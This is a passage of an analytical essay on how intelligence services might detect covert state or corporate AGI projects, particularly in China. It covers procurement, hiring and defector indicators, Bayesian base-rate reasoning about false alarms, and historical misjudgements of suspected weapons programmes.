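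The firm already had the chips and people who knew how to train models. Its aim changed, and a satellite or a power meter would have had little chance of detecting that. The firm announced the change publicly, but if it had kept quiet, outsiders would have had to infer the change from the people it hired and the data it collected, if they were still looking. A service that clears a trading firm once and never checks again could miss a similar change elsewhere.

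DeepSeek also shows that an open statement may attract little attention. Most people outside the field first heard of the company in January 2025, when its R1 model upset stock markets by approaching the performance of American models at lower cost. By September 2026, The Korea Times was describing it as one of several strong Chinese developers. It had previewed a new model, V4, in April, but the Chinese model that most surprised American companies that summer was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which briefly ranked third in the world.

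Trading firms in general do not deserve suspicion, because many own AI chips but very few have become leading AI laboratories. DeepSeek is famous partly because its history is so unusual.

### What the military buys

Procurement records look more objective than statements of intent because they show actual purchases. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 Chinese military notices announcing the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches, sorted them with a language model and checked a sample by hand.

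The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. State-owned arms companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties individually won the most, but of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010, and many advertised products for both civilian and military customers. A service that treated a military contract as a sign of a covert effort would have to investigate well over a thousand organisations, many of them ordinary technology companies that had made a single sale.

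Few of the contracts look large enough to pay for general AI. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Together they would cover less than 7 per cent of the cost of a site big enough to match Grok 4's training run in 100 days. The "AI-related" category is also broad, including self-driving vehicles, virtual reality, logistics systems and factory robots. The notices are good evidence that the Chinese military wants AI for many practical purposes, but they contain no obvious sign of a general-AI project.

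That absence proves little, because McFaul and colleagues had only public documents, and a secret project would presumably pay for things through classified contracts. They note that a firm that does well on public contracts may later be invited to bid for private ones. An analyst might use the public notices to list firms worth watching. They also warn that many of the firms have complicated or disguised ownership, so it can be hard to find out who is behind a supplier.

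The more specific a purchase is, the more it reveals about the buyer's purpose. An order for AI chips fits almost any explanation, while an order for half a million labelled scans suggests a medical project. The 2022 lists include "procurement red flags", but their example is AI software bought by China's police and state security ministries, which would more likely want it for surveillance than for building general AI.

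### Who joins, and who disappears

Staff may be a better guide than purchases, since a team's skills limit what it can do. If all twelve members of a team came from quantitative finance, they are probably working on trading. That would be a less likely explanation for a mix of neuroscientists, specialists in large training runs and people who have published on general AI. But the same mix would also fit Flapping Airplanes, an openly funded American laboratory that takes its inspiration from the brain.

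How people leave matters too. Researchers change jobs all the time, usually for money or because a friend has started a company. It would be stranger if several leading people from different institutions left within a few months, named no new employer, and stopped answering colleagues' emails. The 2022 lists include both concentrations of known researchers and their disappearance, but give no threshold for how many people would have to move, or how quickly, for the team to consider it significant.

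Travel limits are another possible sign. A government hiding a project has reason to keep the people who know about it at home, where foreign intelligence officers cannot easily approach them. But it has much the same reason to restrict staff at a successful commercial laboratory, because what they know is valuable to competitors. A travel ban on a group with no known product would be more suspicious than one on DeepSeek's engineers, though outsiders are less likely to hear about the first kind of ban.

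### People who talk

The surest way to learn what a project is for is to ask someone who works on it. Defectors have exposed hidden weapons programmes before. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, lists the intentions of foreign leaders among the few things that only human sources may be able to obtain. Thomas Mulligan used to recruit and meet agents as a CIA case officer, so he may favour human sources, but he is probably right here, because a good source could explain in one conversation a purpose that years of satellite pictures would not reveal.

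The officer also has to understand the conversation. Case officers work from lists of what their government wants to know, and Mulligan thinks these lists can't keep up with AI. An officer who heard something important about a new training method might not recognise it, and so wouldn't report it. Mulligan recommends basic AI training for all officers, since headquarters can supply the deeper expertise. If Byrnes is right that the crucial algorithms for brain-like AI will seem unimportant until late on, even the source might not know how important the work was.

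Some people inside AI projects may be unusually willing to talk. Mulligan thinks many have mixed feelings about their work because of the dangers it may pose. A researcher who fears losing control of the technology might be unmoved by money or an appeal to national rivalry, but might help a government that seemed likely to handle it more carefully. Such a source could be very valuable, but might also overestimate how close the project was to general AI.

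Other sources will invent things, because intelligence services pay for secrets. A civil servant with a plausible job title can now use a language model to produce names, organisation charts and a steady supply of technical detail about a project that doesn't exist, and an image generator to produce documents and photographs. A secret general-AI project would be especially easy to make up, because the intelligence officer has little to compare it with and may not know enough to ask a difficult question. Mulligan cites an experimental system that used faces and eye movements to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do less well elsewhere.

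A source's story is worth much more if somebody can check part of it another way. If he says the project uses 300 chips in a particular building, an intelligence service can find out whether the building draws about 300 kilowatts. A match would not prove what the chips were for, but a large mismatch would be good reason to doubt the rest of his story. Mulligan's article is about what intelligence officers should do, and he makes few claims about how well any of it works now.

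### What Beijing wants

Evidence about a single building is easier to interpret if analysts know what the government behind it wants. Analysts disagree about what China's government wants, although they have read many of the same documents.

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, Johnson (2025) argues that general AI has moved from a distant research interest to a goal of national policy. He traces the term "general artificial intelligence" from the government's 2017 AI plan, where it appears in a passage on mathematical models and theory, through a state-backed institute founded in Beijing in 2020, the Beijing city government's measures of 2023, competitions in two provinces, and a Shanghai programme of April 2025. That month, the Chinese leader Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that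 China must win the advantage in AI. In August 2025 the government published its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, and Johnson sees research and everyday use as parts of one strategy.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect general AI soon, that its leaders have not made it a national target, and that their real aim is economic development. They say the race is between American companies, which use fear of China to argue against regulation. They also report no sign of a Manhattan Project for general AI.

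Both sides cite the AI+ plan. Johnson argues that its emphasis on large models and AI agents makes general AI part of national planning, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see it as a way to get businesses to adopt AI. The plan's best-known targets fit the second reading better, since they call for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. *China's next five-year bet*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, treats even these numbers as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. Johnson describes the capabilities in the plan as "AGI-adjacent", so his conclusion depends on how close to AGI he thinks they are.

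They also differ over the effect of DeepSeek. Johnson says R1 made general AI look attainable, and he calls Xi's speech a few months later a tacit endorsement of the goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the government responded to DeepSeek's earlier V3 and similar models by promoting adoption even harder. Statements by business leaders are equally ambiguous. Johnson quotes Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, and believes the Party now holds similar views. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names Wu and DeepSeek's Liang as exceptions in an industry that talks more about efficiency and adoption.

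Some of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term that Hannas and colleagues prefer to translate as "general AI" can mean a machine that matches people at most intellectual tasks, or AI with many uses. China's 140-page Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes half a sentence telling officials to explore paths for developing it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first important national policy document to mention AGI. Johnson, however, had found the goal in national policy years earlier. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter replies that the term has been in Chinese plans since 2017, and points to an argument that it means "general-purpose artificial intelligence". If so, the new plan may be less of a change than it appears.

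Events in 2026 have made it somewhat harder to argue that China is not racing toward the frontier of AI. Another article in The Wire China cites Kimi K3 and a strong model from the developer Z.ai to argue that analysts had mistaken Beijing's interest in practical uses for a lack of interest in the frontier. But a company can build an excellent model because customers will pay for it, so the models are better evidence of ability than of aims. Later descriptions of Beijing's priorities still vary. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes the government as preoccupied with control and with widespread use of AI. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that a senior official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and that engineers at leading Chinese laboratories said they were still months or more behind.

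The two sides are partly answering different questions. Johnson has good evidence that parts of the Chinese state openly fund research into general AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke have good evidence that, at least until late 2025, the leadership gave more attention to adoption. Both can be true because China has so many ministries, provinces and companies.

The dispute is also about public policy, so settling it would reveal little about a covert effort. A government that openly funds general-AI institutes might not need a secret one, or might keep its most promising work out of them. A government that cares mainly about adoption might still fund a small secret project in case its advisers are wrong. Seeing no sign of a Manhattan Project is fairly reassuring about very large sites, which are difficult to hide completely, but much less so about a dozen researchers with 300 chips.

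## Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

Suppose an intelligence service lists 50,000 organisations with enough AI chips to interest it, and five of them are covert general-AI efforts. Suppose also that an indicator, such as a sudden stop in publishing, appears at 90 per cent of covert efforts and only 1 per cent of ordinary organisations. These numbers are made up, and real indicators are probably worse. On average, this one would flag 4.5 of the five covert efforts. It would also flag 1 per cent of the other 49,995, or about 500, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

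Ordinary organisations outnumber covert efforts by about 10,000 to one, so even 1 per cent of ordinary organisations is about a hundred times as many as all the covert efforts.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that analysts can extend to further evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. In the example, the prior odds that an organisation is a covert effort are 5 to 49,995, or 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is 90 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 90. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, which is a probability of 0.9 per cent.

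Jack Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction*, an account of a CIA experiment in 1967, explains the rule with two boxes of poker chips. Red chips make up 60 per cent of one box and 40 per cent of the other, and the rest are blue. A gambler has one of the boxes but doesn't know which, so he starts at even odds. Each red chip he draws multiplies the odds that he has the mostly red box by 1.5, and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. After 12 red chips and 8 blue ones, the odds are about 5 to 1. After 56 red and 44 blue, they are about 130 to 1. Many pieces of weak evidence can therefore settle a question, if the pieces are independent of one another.

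An indicator that is common among ordinary organisations cannot have a large likelihood ratio. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, identifies 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and flags at least 88 of them for documented ties. If about a tenth of ordinary organisations have such ties, the likelihood ratio can't be more than about 10, even if every covert effort has them.

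### Two signs with one cause

Suppose the service adds a second indicator, purchases through intermediaries, which also appears at 90 per cent of covert efforts and 1 per cent of ordinary organisations. If the two indicators are independent, analysts can multiply the odds by 90 again. The odds become 8,100 to 9,999, and the probability rises from 0.9 to 45 per cent. On average, four covert efforts and five ordinary organisations would show both signs. The service would also miss nearly one of the five covert efforts, because each indicator is absent from a tenth of them.

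Independence here means that an ordinary organisation that has stopped publishing is no more likely than any other to hide its purchases. This is unlikely to hold for trading firms, which do both to keep their methods from competitors. The table shows what happens if some of the 500 ordinary organisations with the first sign also have the second for the same reason.

| Share of the 500 false alarms that also hide purchases | False alarms left | Chance that an organisation with both signs is a covert effort |
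|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 5 | 45% |
| 10% | 50 | 7% |
| 50% | 250 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 500 | 0.8% |

In every row, each indicator still flags 1 per cent of ordinary organisations, so an analyst would miss the overlap unless they tested both indicators on the same organisations. In the last row, adding the second indicator makes the list slightly worse, because it removes some covert efforts and no ordinary organisations.

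Zlotnick's working rule for this problem was to combine items so closely related that counting them separately would be double counting. The CIA's analysts treated a series of photographs of one missile site under construction as a single piece of evidence about whether it was ready, and did the same with repeated broadcasts on one propaganda theme. By the same rule, missing papers and hidden purchases might count as one piece of evidence that an organisation is secretive. A trading firm has good reason to hide its purchases, so a better second indicator would be something that commercial secrecy doesn't explain, such as hiring neuroscientists, which the firm has little reason to do.

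### False alarms from a meter that never stops

Power metering raises the same problem over time, because the detector classifies the meter's readings every few minutes. Kimpson and colleagues set their simulated detector to give a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute windows. A day has 288 such windows, so a site that only ran finished models would set off nearly three false alarms a day. If inspectors metered the 280 or so largest sites, they would get about 800 a day.

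The researchers therefore also tested a procedure that keeps a running score for each site. When a window looks more like training than 99 per cent of harmless windows do, the procedure multiplies the score by 5. A typical harmless window multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds only when the score passes 1,000. In theory, this keeps the chance of a false alarm below 0.1 per cent per site, however long the watch lasts, and the simulated runs roughly matched that limit. With 280 sites, inspectors would have about a one-in-four chance of getting any false alarm during the whole watch.

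This guarantee depends on the harmless windows being independent, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that they may not be in a real building. A hospital's nightly scans could make many windows look suspicious for the same innocent reason, which would raise the score quickly.

An alarm may have a likelihood ratio of several hundred for distinguishing a site that is training models from one that is running finished models, but only about 1 for distinguishing a covert effort from a bank, since both train models. An analyst who used the first ratio for the second question would greatly overestimate the odds of a covert effort.

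### Evidence that fits every explanation

Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, gave analysts a rule for avoiding this mistake without arithmetic. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a CIA collection of articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986, he advises them to list all the plausible hypotheses and ask how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits all of them doesn't help analysts choose between them. A fever, for example, is a good sign that a patient is ill but is little help in diagnosing which illness the patient has.

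Evidence is worthless for telling hypotheses apart only if it is equally likely under all of them, which in Bayes' rule means a likelihood ratio of 1. The silence of the twelve researchers fits both a trading firm and a covert effort, but it might still be somewhat more likely in one case than the other.

The 1967 experiment used evidence that the CIA had collected before the Cuban missile crisis. Analysts compared the hypothesis that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba with the hypothesis that it would send only other weapons. Their starting odds, for January 1962, were 10 to 1 against missiles. The Soviet Union had never sent such missiles to another country, and aerial photographs had not confirmed any of the more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba.

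The analysts then gave each new piece of evidence a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating. One source reported a Cuban official's boast that Cuba would become the "buckle" in a belt of bases. The analysts judged such a boast 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not, but gave the report only a 50 per cent chance of being accurate. For reports that might be pure invention, the method raises the likelihood ratio to the power of the reliability rating, which reduced the 1.5 to about 1.2. Signs of friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union counted slightly against missiles and offset most of this increase.

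By mid-September the calculated odds had moved to 3 to 1 against, and by the end of the first week of October they were even. American photographs confirmed the missiles about a week later. Zlotnick says the September result supported the CIA's published estimate at the time, which judged missiles unlikely, but the calculation also showed how fast the odds were shifting. The analysts in 1967 knew how the crisis had turned out, which may have influenced their ratings even though they tried to judge the evidence as it looked in 1962.

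Intelligence collection on Cuba was massive, but all this evidence together multiplied the odds by only 10. In the worked example, the same tenfold increase would raise the probability that an organisation was a covert effort from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The CIA also tried the method on other subjects. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, a later paper that draws on a Middle East study, describes that study as less satisfying and less impressive than two others.

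In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick also warns against hypotheses that are too broad. Suppose a large country moves troops towards a small neighbour's border, and earlier threats have already shown that it is at least trying to frighten that neighbour. The real alternative to an invasion is then intimidation without one. Troop movements are almost as likely in that case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. They seem like strong evidence of an invasion only when the alternative is that nothing unusual is happening. "Ordinary" is similarly too broad for a secret building, because it covers both an office block and a military bunker.

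### The claim about Beijing Military City

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's military was building a complex about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. AsiaNews' *A military command centre 10 times larger than the Pentagon* (2025), summarising that report, says the site covers at least 1,500 acres and has deep holes that military experts think are for hardened bunkers. American intelligence expects it to be a wartime command centre. Signs forbid photographs and drones, guards push visitors back, and the Chinese internet has no official mention of the site. Taiwan News quotes Renny Babiarz, a former American government imagery analyst, who sees several possible underground facilities but says he would need more information to assess them fully. Next Wave Wire's *Satellite Photos Renew Scrutiny of China’s ‘Military City’* (2026) reports that Beijing still hadn't said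 what the site was for as of May 2026.

In August 2025, Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* that China "may be considering" a very large data centre campus at the site for developing general AI. His newsletter post *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* goes further, arguing that a military complex would explain the guards and give China plausible deniability. The site also has room to expand and a lake that could provide cooling, and Webster thinks one large campus would train models more efficiently than several distant ones. He accepts that the site is probably a command centre as well.

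These facts mostly fail Heuer's test. The serious alternative is a secret command bunker, which would also have the guards, signs, digging and official silence. They would be strong evidence of something secret if the alternative were a housing estate. The size of the site may count for a little, although a command centre for a nuclear war could also be very large. Webster compares its 1,500 acres with about 92 for a planned Meta campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres appears to be the floor area of Meta's buildings, not the land they stand on. His other points show that China could put a data centre there, which is true of many places.

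Webster also says that he found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" in a preliminary review that he describes as non-specialist. He adds that if China's leaders were committed to a covert programme, they would try to conceal any evidence. This is true, so the lack of evidence isn't strong evidence against his claim, but it isn't evidence for the claim either.

Suppose an outsider has a 20 per cent chance of noticing signs of a well-concealed data centre and, if there is only a bunker, a 1 per cent chance of mistaking its generators and cooling units for a data centre. The chance of finding nothing is then 80 per cent if the data centre exists and 99 per cent if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81, so a fruitless search should make the outsider slightly less confident that a data centre exists. Better concealment can raise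 this ratio to at most 1, when the outsider is no more likely to notice signs of a data centre if one exists than if there is only a bunker. More generally, if finding a data centre's cooling towers would raise the probability of a covert programme, then looking for them and not finding them has to lower it, if only a little.

Missing evidence can support a suspicion when ordinary work would have produced that evidence, as with the nuclear fission papers that Flyorov looked for and didn't find. Nobody would expect an ordinary command bunker to have visible AI facilities, so their absence at the Beijing site is no reason to suspect that the site is anything else.

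The claim's credibility therefore depends almost entirely on how likely it seemed beforehand. Webster wrote in August that there was little public evidence that the Chinese state saw a general-AI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat that called for extreme measures. Johnson would put more weight on Beijing's interest in general AI, but he finds that interest written openly into state plans, which gives no reason to expect a hidden programme at this site. Webster says only that the complex "may" hide such a programme, which is a reasonable suggestion of where to look. An electricity connection of several hundred megawatts would be real evidence, since a command centre would presumably need much less.

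### When the probability is high enough to act

A suspicion does not have to be probable to justify doing something about it. Let p be the probability that an organisation is a covert effort, F the cost of acting against an ordinary organisation, and M the cost of failing to act against a covert one. If the service acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, its expected cost is p × M. Acting is better when

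(1 − p) × F < p × M,

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the service should act when the probability that an organisation is a target exceeds 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as harmful. In the worked example, an organisation with one indicator has a 0.9 per cent probability of being a target, so acting would make sense only if a miss were more than about 111 times as harmful as a false alarm. With two independent indicators, 1.2 times as harmful would be enough.

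The formula assumes that acting against a covert effort always prevents the harm. If acting works only half the time, the service has to halve M and needs a higher probability before it acts. F also depends on the action. Reading an innocent company's published accounts takes little effort and does almost no harm, so a very small probability is enough to justify it. Publicly accusing a foreign government requires a much higher probability.

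That difference is why cheap checks should come before expensive ones. Suppose it costs $100 to check whether an organisation has stopped publishing and $20,000 to trace its purchases. Checking publications first costs $5 million for all 50,000 organisations, and tracing the purchases of the remaining 504 costs about $10 million. Tracing all 50,000 organisations' purchases first would cost $1 billion. If the indicators are independent, either order leaves nine organisations on average, and the service can then afford a much more expensive step for each, such as trying to recruit someone who works there.

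Each extra check also misses some covert efforts. With a third independent check as good as the first two, about 99 per cent of the organisations that showed all three signs would be covert efforts, but the service would miss more than a quarter of all covert efforts. The service could loosen the first check so that it caught 99 per cent of covert efforts and flagged 10 per cent of ordinary organisations. After both checks, an average of 4.5 covert efforts would remain instead of 4.1, but 50 ordinary organisations would remain instead of five, and the service would spend about $90 million more on tracing purchases.

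The checks also need repeating. Zlotnick points out that evidence about a government's current policy loses value over time, because governments change their minds. Companies also change their minds, as High-Flyer did when its founder started DeepSeek.

### If the base rate is wrong

Nobody knows how many covert efforts exist, so the five in the example are a guess, and the calculation looks more precise than it is. Hannas and colleagues listed about 30 Chinese institutions, but there is no reliable way to estimate the number of hidden projects from a count of open work.

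The table shows the effect of a wrong guess about the number of covert efforts by repeating the example with ten times fewer and ten times more. An average of 0.5 can mean an even chance of one covert effort or none.

| Covert efforts among 50,000 | Probability after one indicator | Probability after two independent indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 50 | 8% | 89% |

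After one indicator, most flags are false in all three rows, so that conclusion doesn't depend much on the guessed starting odds. After two, an organisation could be almost certainly worth acting against or very probably innocent, depending on those odds. The CIA had the same difficulty with Cuba, where there were so few separate pieces of evidence that the starting odds largely determined the result.

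The other numbers are uncertain as well. A service can measure the false-alarm rate by testing an indicator on organisations it knows are ordinary. If the true rate is 2 per cent instead of 1, the probability after two indicators falls from 45 to 17 per cent. The service has no good way to measure how often the indicator catches covert general-AI efforts, because it has no known examples to test the indicator on.

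Zlotnick recommends repeating the calculation with different figures and finding out why some lead to a different conclusion. He also suggests that analysts with little evidence might report only how far it has shifted the odds. For example, they could tell ministers that a new report has tripled the odds of a covert effort, and leave the starting odds open to argument.

A service can also improve the base rate by searching a smaller group. If one of the five covert efforts was at one of the roughly 280 largest sites, a single indicator as good as the one in the example would give correct alarms there about a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent across all 50,000 organisations. A search limited to those sites would miss the other four efforts.

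Analysts who refuse to guess a base rate still assume one when they reach a conclusion. If an official says that an organisation with only one of these indicators is probably a covert effort, the official is assuming, perhaps without realising it, that about 550 of the 50,000 organisations are covert efforts.

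## What past searches for dual-use weapons programmes found

An intelligence service has no known covert general-AI efforts to test its indicators on, but it can learn from searches for hidden weapons programmes. Much of the equipment in such programmes is dual-use, meaning it also has lawful uses. In the four cases below, analysts had to decide whether they were looking at a banned programme or something lawful that resembled one. In three of them, at least some American analysts saw a weapons programme that wasn't there. In the fourth, Western governments suspected a programme for years without learning how large it was.

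### An earthquake under the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a shock of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons underground until 1990. Russia had signed a treaty the year before banning all nuclear tests, so the shock was either an earthquake or a serious violation. CIA analysts first told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. At the end of August, according to Arms Control Today, the American government had reached no conclusion but said publicly that the event had "explosive characteristics". Russia's atomic energy minister called it an ordinary earthquake.

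The suspicion had some basis, since a panel of experts later agreed with the CIA that Russia had probably carried out weapons-related tests of some kind on the islands that month. But an earthquake could still happen near a test site while work was under way, so the activity fitted both explanations.

The best evidence against a nuclear test was the location. Earthquakes and explosions both send out compressional waves (P waves) and slower shear waves (S waves), so the delay between their arrivals grows with distance from the source. At typical speeds of about 8 and 4.6 kilometres a second, the delay grows by a second for roughly every 11 kilometres. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, compared records from a station in northern Finland and found that the delay was about eight seconds longer than for a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. The source was therefore 80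 or 90 kilometres farther from the station than the 1990 explosion.

Other stations placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 100 kilometres from the test site, where the water is around 400 metres deep. A nuclear test there would have needed a vast drilling operation, and nobody had seen one. Richards and Kim concluded that the event must have been an earthquake.

The relative strength of the seismic waves was further evidence of an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction, which makes strong P waves and relatively weak S waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes relatively stronger S waves. In the Finnish records, the ratio of P to S at high frequencies was lower for the August event than for past nuclear explosions, as it usually is for earthquakes. An aftershock also followed about four hours later, which is common after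 earthquakes but would not be detectable after a small explosion at Novaya Zemlya.

But Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, Norway's seismic research institute, considered the P/S ratio inconclusive. Ringdal (1998) argued that the ratio at Novaya Zemlya seems to change with the size of the source. The 1990 explosion was about a hundred times as large as the August event, so the two records may not be a fair comparison. Another standard test compares an event's body waves, which pass through the Earth, with its surface waves, which are relatively weak after an explosion. Ringdal (1997) couldn't apply this test because the August event was too small for his team to find any surface waves.

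Based on the location, the panel decided that the event was almost certainly not nuclear and had nothing to do with the activity at the test site, which was what governments cared about. The panel left open whether the cause was an earthquake or a conventional explosion. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a strong consensus developed among seismologists in four countries that it was a small earthquake. *Comparison of location procedures* (Schweitzer and Kennett, 2002) still examined whether it could have been an underwater explosion, because the original stations could not fix its depth.

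A prototype data centre for the nuclear test-ban treaty automatically located the seismic event near a Russian test site within about an hour, and its experts confirmed the location within days. The American government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). The nearest treaty station was out of service that day, but this doesn't explain the delay, since other stations had recorded the event well enough to locate it. Richards and Kim suspected that officials found it hard to accept how much outside seismologists had contributed using non-treaty stations.

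### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Satellite photographs taken in 1989 showed tunnels and pipelines under construction at Kumchang-ri, in north-western North Korea. Suspicion that this was a nuclear site grew when American analysts learned that the military construction crew from the Yongbyon nuclear complex was also working there, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The piles of excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor, and dams and a pipeline at the site might have been for cooling it.

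By August 1998, analysts believed about 15,000 North Koreans were building either a reactor or a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*. Either would have broken the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for oil and safer reactors.

The same signs fitted an ordinary North Korean military or industrial site. Kenneth Quinones, a former American diplomat who had travelled widely in the country, wrote in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that it puts many kinds of facility underground, and he urged the United States to inspect the site before drawing conclusions. South Korean reports of high-voltage wire and a large guard force were no more helpful, because North Korea guards many places.

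American agencies disagreed about the photographs. CNN (2013) quotes Sandy Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser at the time, as saying that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was "adamant" and saw the hole as perfectly suited to a reactor. Other agencies, including the CIA, were more sceptical, and one senior official could think of innocent explanations for nearly everything the DIA pointed to. These are recollections from years later. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998* (1998) cites an unnamed source who said DIA experts had tentatively concluded that the tunnels might have nothing to do with nuclear work. Perhaps the agency was divided, or the source was wrong.

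In *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019), an article in the CIA's journal, former CIA analysis manager Torrey Froscher blames the error partly on the DIA's earlier beliefs. The DIA's director had already told Congress that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever it signed. Froscher warns that analysts who are sure secret work is going on somewhere are likely to think they have found it even if it doesn't exist.

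North Korea first asked for $300 million to let Americans into the site, then agreed to a visit and received food aid. Accounts of the aid range from 100,000 tons of potatoes to 600,000 tons of food, probably because they count different shipments. In May 1999 a team of 14 Americans spent three days at the site. They chose their own route through the tunnels, filmed them and measured every underground area. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the State Department's report, which describes a nearly complete excavation, mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

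The lack of equipment was not decisive, because a future reactor hall would also have been empty in May 1999. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reports that the State Department's spokesman said the site was not yet at a stage where anything except construction machinery would be expected. The measurements were much better evidence. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, the site was the wrong size and layout for a plutonium reactor, especially one of the Yongbyon type, and poorly designed for a plutonium extraction plant. Photographs from above could show how much soil came out of the mountain, but not the shape of the space inside.

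The visit came nine months after the story reached the press and about ten years after the first photographs. The State Department (2000) reported that a second team went in May 2000 and found the tunnels unchanged and still empty. The inspectors left open whether North Korea could adapt the site later with substantial modifications, and outsiders still don't know what it was for. NTI repeats a defector's claim that the site ventilated an underground uranium mill about 30 kilometres away, but the claim reached South Korea through a translated Chinese interrogation report.

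Although the DIA was wrong about the mountain, it had good reason to distrust the North Korean government, which did have a covert nuclear effort at about this time. By the late 1990s American agencies were worried that North Korea was obtaining uranium enrichment technology from Pakistan, and in 2002 the CIA told Congress that it had begun seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials in 2001.

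### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001, intelligence reports said that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6, and foreign authorities later seized a shipment. The tubes were 81 millimetres across and about 900 millimetres long, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. Iraq had also demanded that each tube match its specified size unusually closely.

The CIA thought Iraq's tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outward, and thousands of centrifuges together can produce uranium for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which employs the US government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were more likely bodies for the Nasser 81, a small Iraqi artillery rocket.

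The strong aluminium, 81-millimetre diameter and foreign purchase of Iraq's tubes fitted both a nuclear use and rockets. The tight tolerances also fitted both, although the CIA and the DIA said they went far beyond what any non-nuclear use would need. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* reports that engineers outside the CIA disagreed, saying unskilled rocket builders would ask for very precise tubes because they didn't know which details of a foreign design mattered and would try to copy it as exactly as possible. The CIA's side also thought Iraq was paying premium prices, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department a higher price than Iraq had negotiated.

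Other details showed fairly well whether the tubes were meant for rockets or centrifuges. The Department of Energy pointed out that in 1996 Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 tubes of the same alloy to international inspectors, who knew that it used such tubes for rockets. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* reports that the dimensions were also the same, and that Iraq had tested much better centrifuges before 1991. A centrifuge plant would also have needed hundreds of thousands of other specialised parts, and there was no evidence that Iraq was trying to buy them.

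Most American intelligence agencies still took the CIA's view in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, an official summary of what the agencies collectively believed. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, explains how this happened. Analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges. Everyone agreed that they could, with some modification, but this was equally true if Iraq wanted them for rockets, so it didn't help show which purpose Iraq had in mind.

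The army's experts on conventional weapons, who should have known the lawful use best, made an important technical mistake when they said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. Their view made the CIA more confident. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable cover story. The commission concluded that the theory had become almost impossible to disprove, because analysts took both supporting and contradictory facts as evidence for it.

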